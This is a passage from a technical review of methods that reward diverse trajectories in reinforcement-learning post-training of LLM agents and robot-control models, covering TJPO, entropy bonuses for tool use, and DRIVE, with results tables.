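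Separate attempts by one policy are independent, so "less correlated" can't be taken literally. The simplest interpretation is that a narrow policy fails at the same step nearly every time, whereas a more varied one sometimes gets past it. This is consistent with the entropy measured after GRPO. The policies had similar entropy on the first tokens of a command, and the extra entropy appeared in later tokens, where the arguments, flags and paths usually are.

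### Choosing what should vary

Fu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents*, let the developer decide which differences matter. Their method, Trajectory-guided Joint Policy Optimization (TJPO), turns each trajectory into a list of numbers, or descriptor. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, one descriptor is the share of the agent's moves that go to each location. The trajectory then earns credit for its average distance from the others in its rollout group:

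$$c_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \ne i} \lVert z_i - z_j \rVert$$

Here $z_i$ is the descriptor of trajectory $i$ and $G$ is the group size. TJPO standardises the credit within the group and adds it to the advantage with weight $\lambda$. The credit has to differ between trajectories because subtracting the group average would cancel a bonus they all shared.

One task was to put a spray bottle in a cabinet. The baseline, GiGPO, a relative of GRPO, went from countertop to dresser to cabinet in seven of eight attempts. With TJPO, three attempts went straight to the toilet, where there was also a bottle, four checked the countertop first, and one took the dresser route. The average distance between descriptors was 0.118 with GiGPO and 0.318 with TJPO, and all 16 attempts succeeded.

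On the main ALFWorld test, the location descriptor raised diversity among successful trajectories from 0.086 to 0.132, while success fell from 91.6% to 90.5%. With a descriptor based on types of action, success fell further, to 86.8%. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, diversity rose from 0.015 to 0.068 in the sequence of move directions and from 0.009 to 0.052 in the squares visited. TJPO rewards these kinds of diversity, so the gains don't show that the variety is useful.

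Fu and colleagues tested usefulness separately, on 15 ALFWorld tasks where the agent could find the object in either of two independent places. They either told the agent to avoid one place or made it unavailable without warning.

| Condition | GiGPO | TJPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary task | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| Instruction to avoid a place | 77.1% | 85.4% |
| Place unavailable | 77.9% | 85.4% |

Each place was blocked in turn, so varying the first choice wouldn't by itself avoid more blockages. The gain under disruption suggests the TJPO policy was better at finding another route. But the test covers few tasks, and each method had only one training run, so the difference could partly reflect luck in training.

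### Rewarding tool calls or rewarding variety

*Diversity Over Frequency* (Kim, Tan and Kim, 2026) studies an agent that answers questions about the positions of objects in photographs and can zoom in on part of the image. It compares ordinary reinforcement learning with two variants, one that adds a bonus for correct answers that used the tool and one that adds an entropy bonus when entropy falls below a target. It also measures the diversity of the agent's actions directly, by how much its crops of the same image overlapped partway through training.

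| Training | Accuracy | Final share of attempts using the tool | Crop overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.2% | 2% | 0.554 |
| Tool-call bonus | 59.9% | 100% | 0.557 |
| Entropy bonus | 62.9% | 3% | 0.494 |
| Tool banned | 58.1% | 0% | none |
| Tool banned, entropy bonus | 57.8% | 0% | none |

The tool-call bonus produced about three times as many crops per question, but they covered mostly the same parts of the image. The entropy bonus spread the crops more widely and improved accuracy by 3.7 points, even though the agent had almost stopped zooming by the end. The entropy bonus didn't help when the tool was unavailable, so its benefit seems to depend on what the agent saw while exploring. Using it for only the first 60 steps still gave 62.5% accuracy. The three main methods ranked in the same order on medical images with a different set of tools, scoring 46.3%, 47.2% and 48.8%.

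### When successful behaviour becomes more diverse

Task success and diversity among successful trajectories can rise together. *Many Ways to Succeed* (Li, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) examined two robot-control models, which turn camera images and instructions into movements. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised success from 41% to 75% in one and from 52% to 77% in the other. Successful trajectories became more different from one another, although trajectories as a whole became more alike.

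Li and colleagues compared trajectories only if they shared a task and starting conditions. They represented each trajectory by embeddings of what the robot observed at each decision, then aligned pairs of trajectories in time so that slow and fast executions of the same movement would still match.

All three changes can happen together because the overall average also includes failures. If $p$ is the success rate, the average similarity between two random attempts is

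$$S = p^2 S_{\text{both succeed}} + 2p(1-p)\,S_{\text{one succeeds}} + (1-p)^2 S_{\text{both fail}}$$

Suppose failures have an average similarity of 0.2 to each other and 0.3 to successes. Training raises the success rate $p$ from 0.41 to 0.75 and lowers the average similarity between successes from 0.8 to 0.7. Overall similarity still rises, from 0.35 to 0.52, because pairs of successes go from 17% of all pairs to 56%. For instance, before training, a robot might reach for an object from both sides but succeed only from the left. If training makes the right-hand approach work and removes a lot of aimless movement, the robot's behaviour as a whole can become less varied even though its successes become more varied.

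The extra variety among successes could have other explanations. Some starting conditions may have had too few successes to compare before training, and those conditions could allow more varied solutions. The embeddings also come from the policy itself, so training may have changed the measure of variety, although a uniform shift wouldn't move the two averages in opposite directions.

The result is consistent with the drop in PCMD among correct answers on ModeBench. The robots still failed about a quarter of the time, so training could turn failed approaches into successful ones. In the earlier two-answer calculation, most of the narrowing came after success passed 90%.

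Li and colleagues then added a bonus for successful trajectories that differ from the rest of their group, a method they call DRIVE. In simulation, average success under unfamiliar conditions rose from 48.1% to 53.4% for one model and from 71.1% to 73.1% for the other. On a physical robot, it rose from 64.1% to 73.3% (from 77 to 88 successes in 120 trials), a difference that could be due to chance. When they also gave the bonus to failures, success under familiar conditions was lower.
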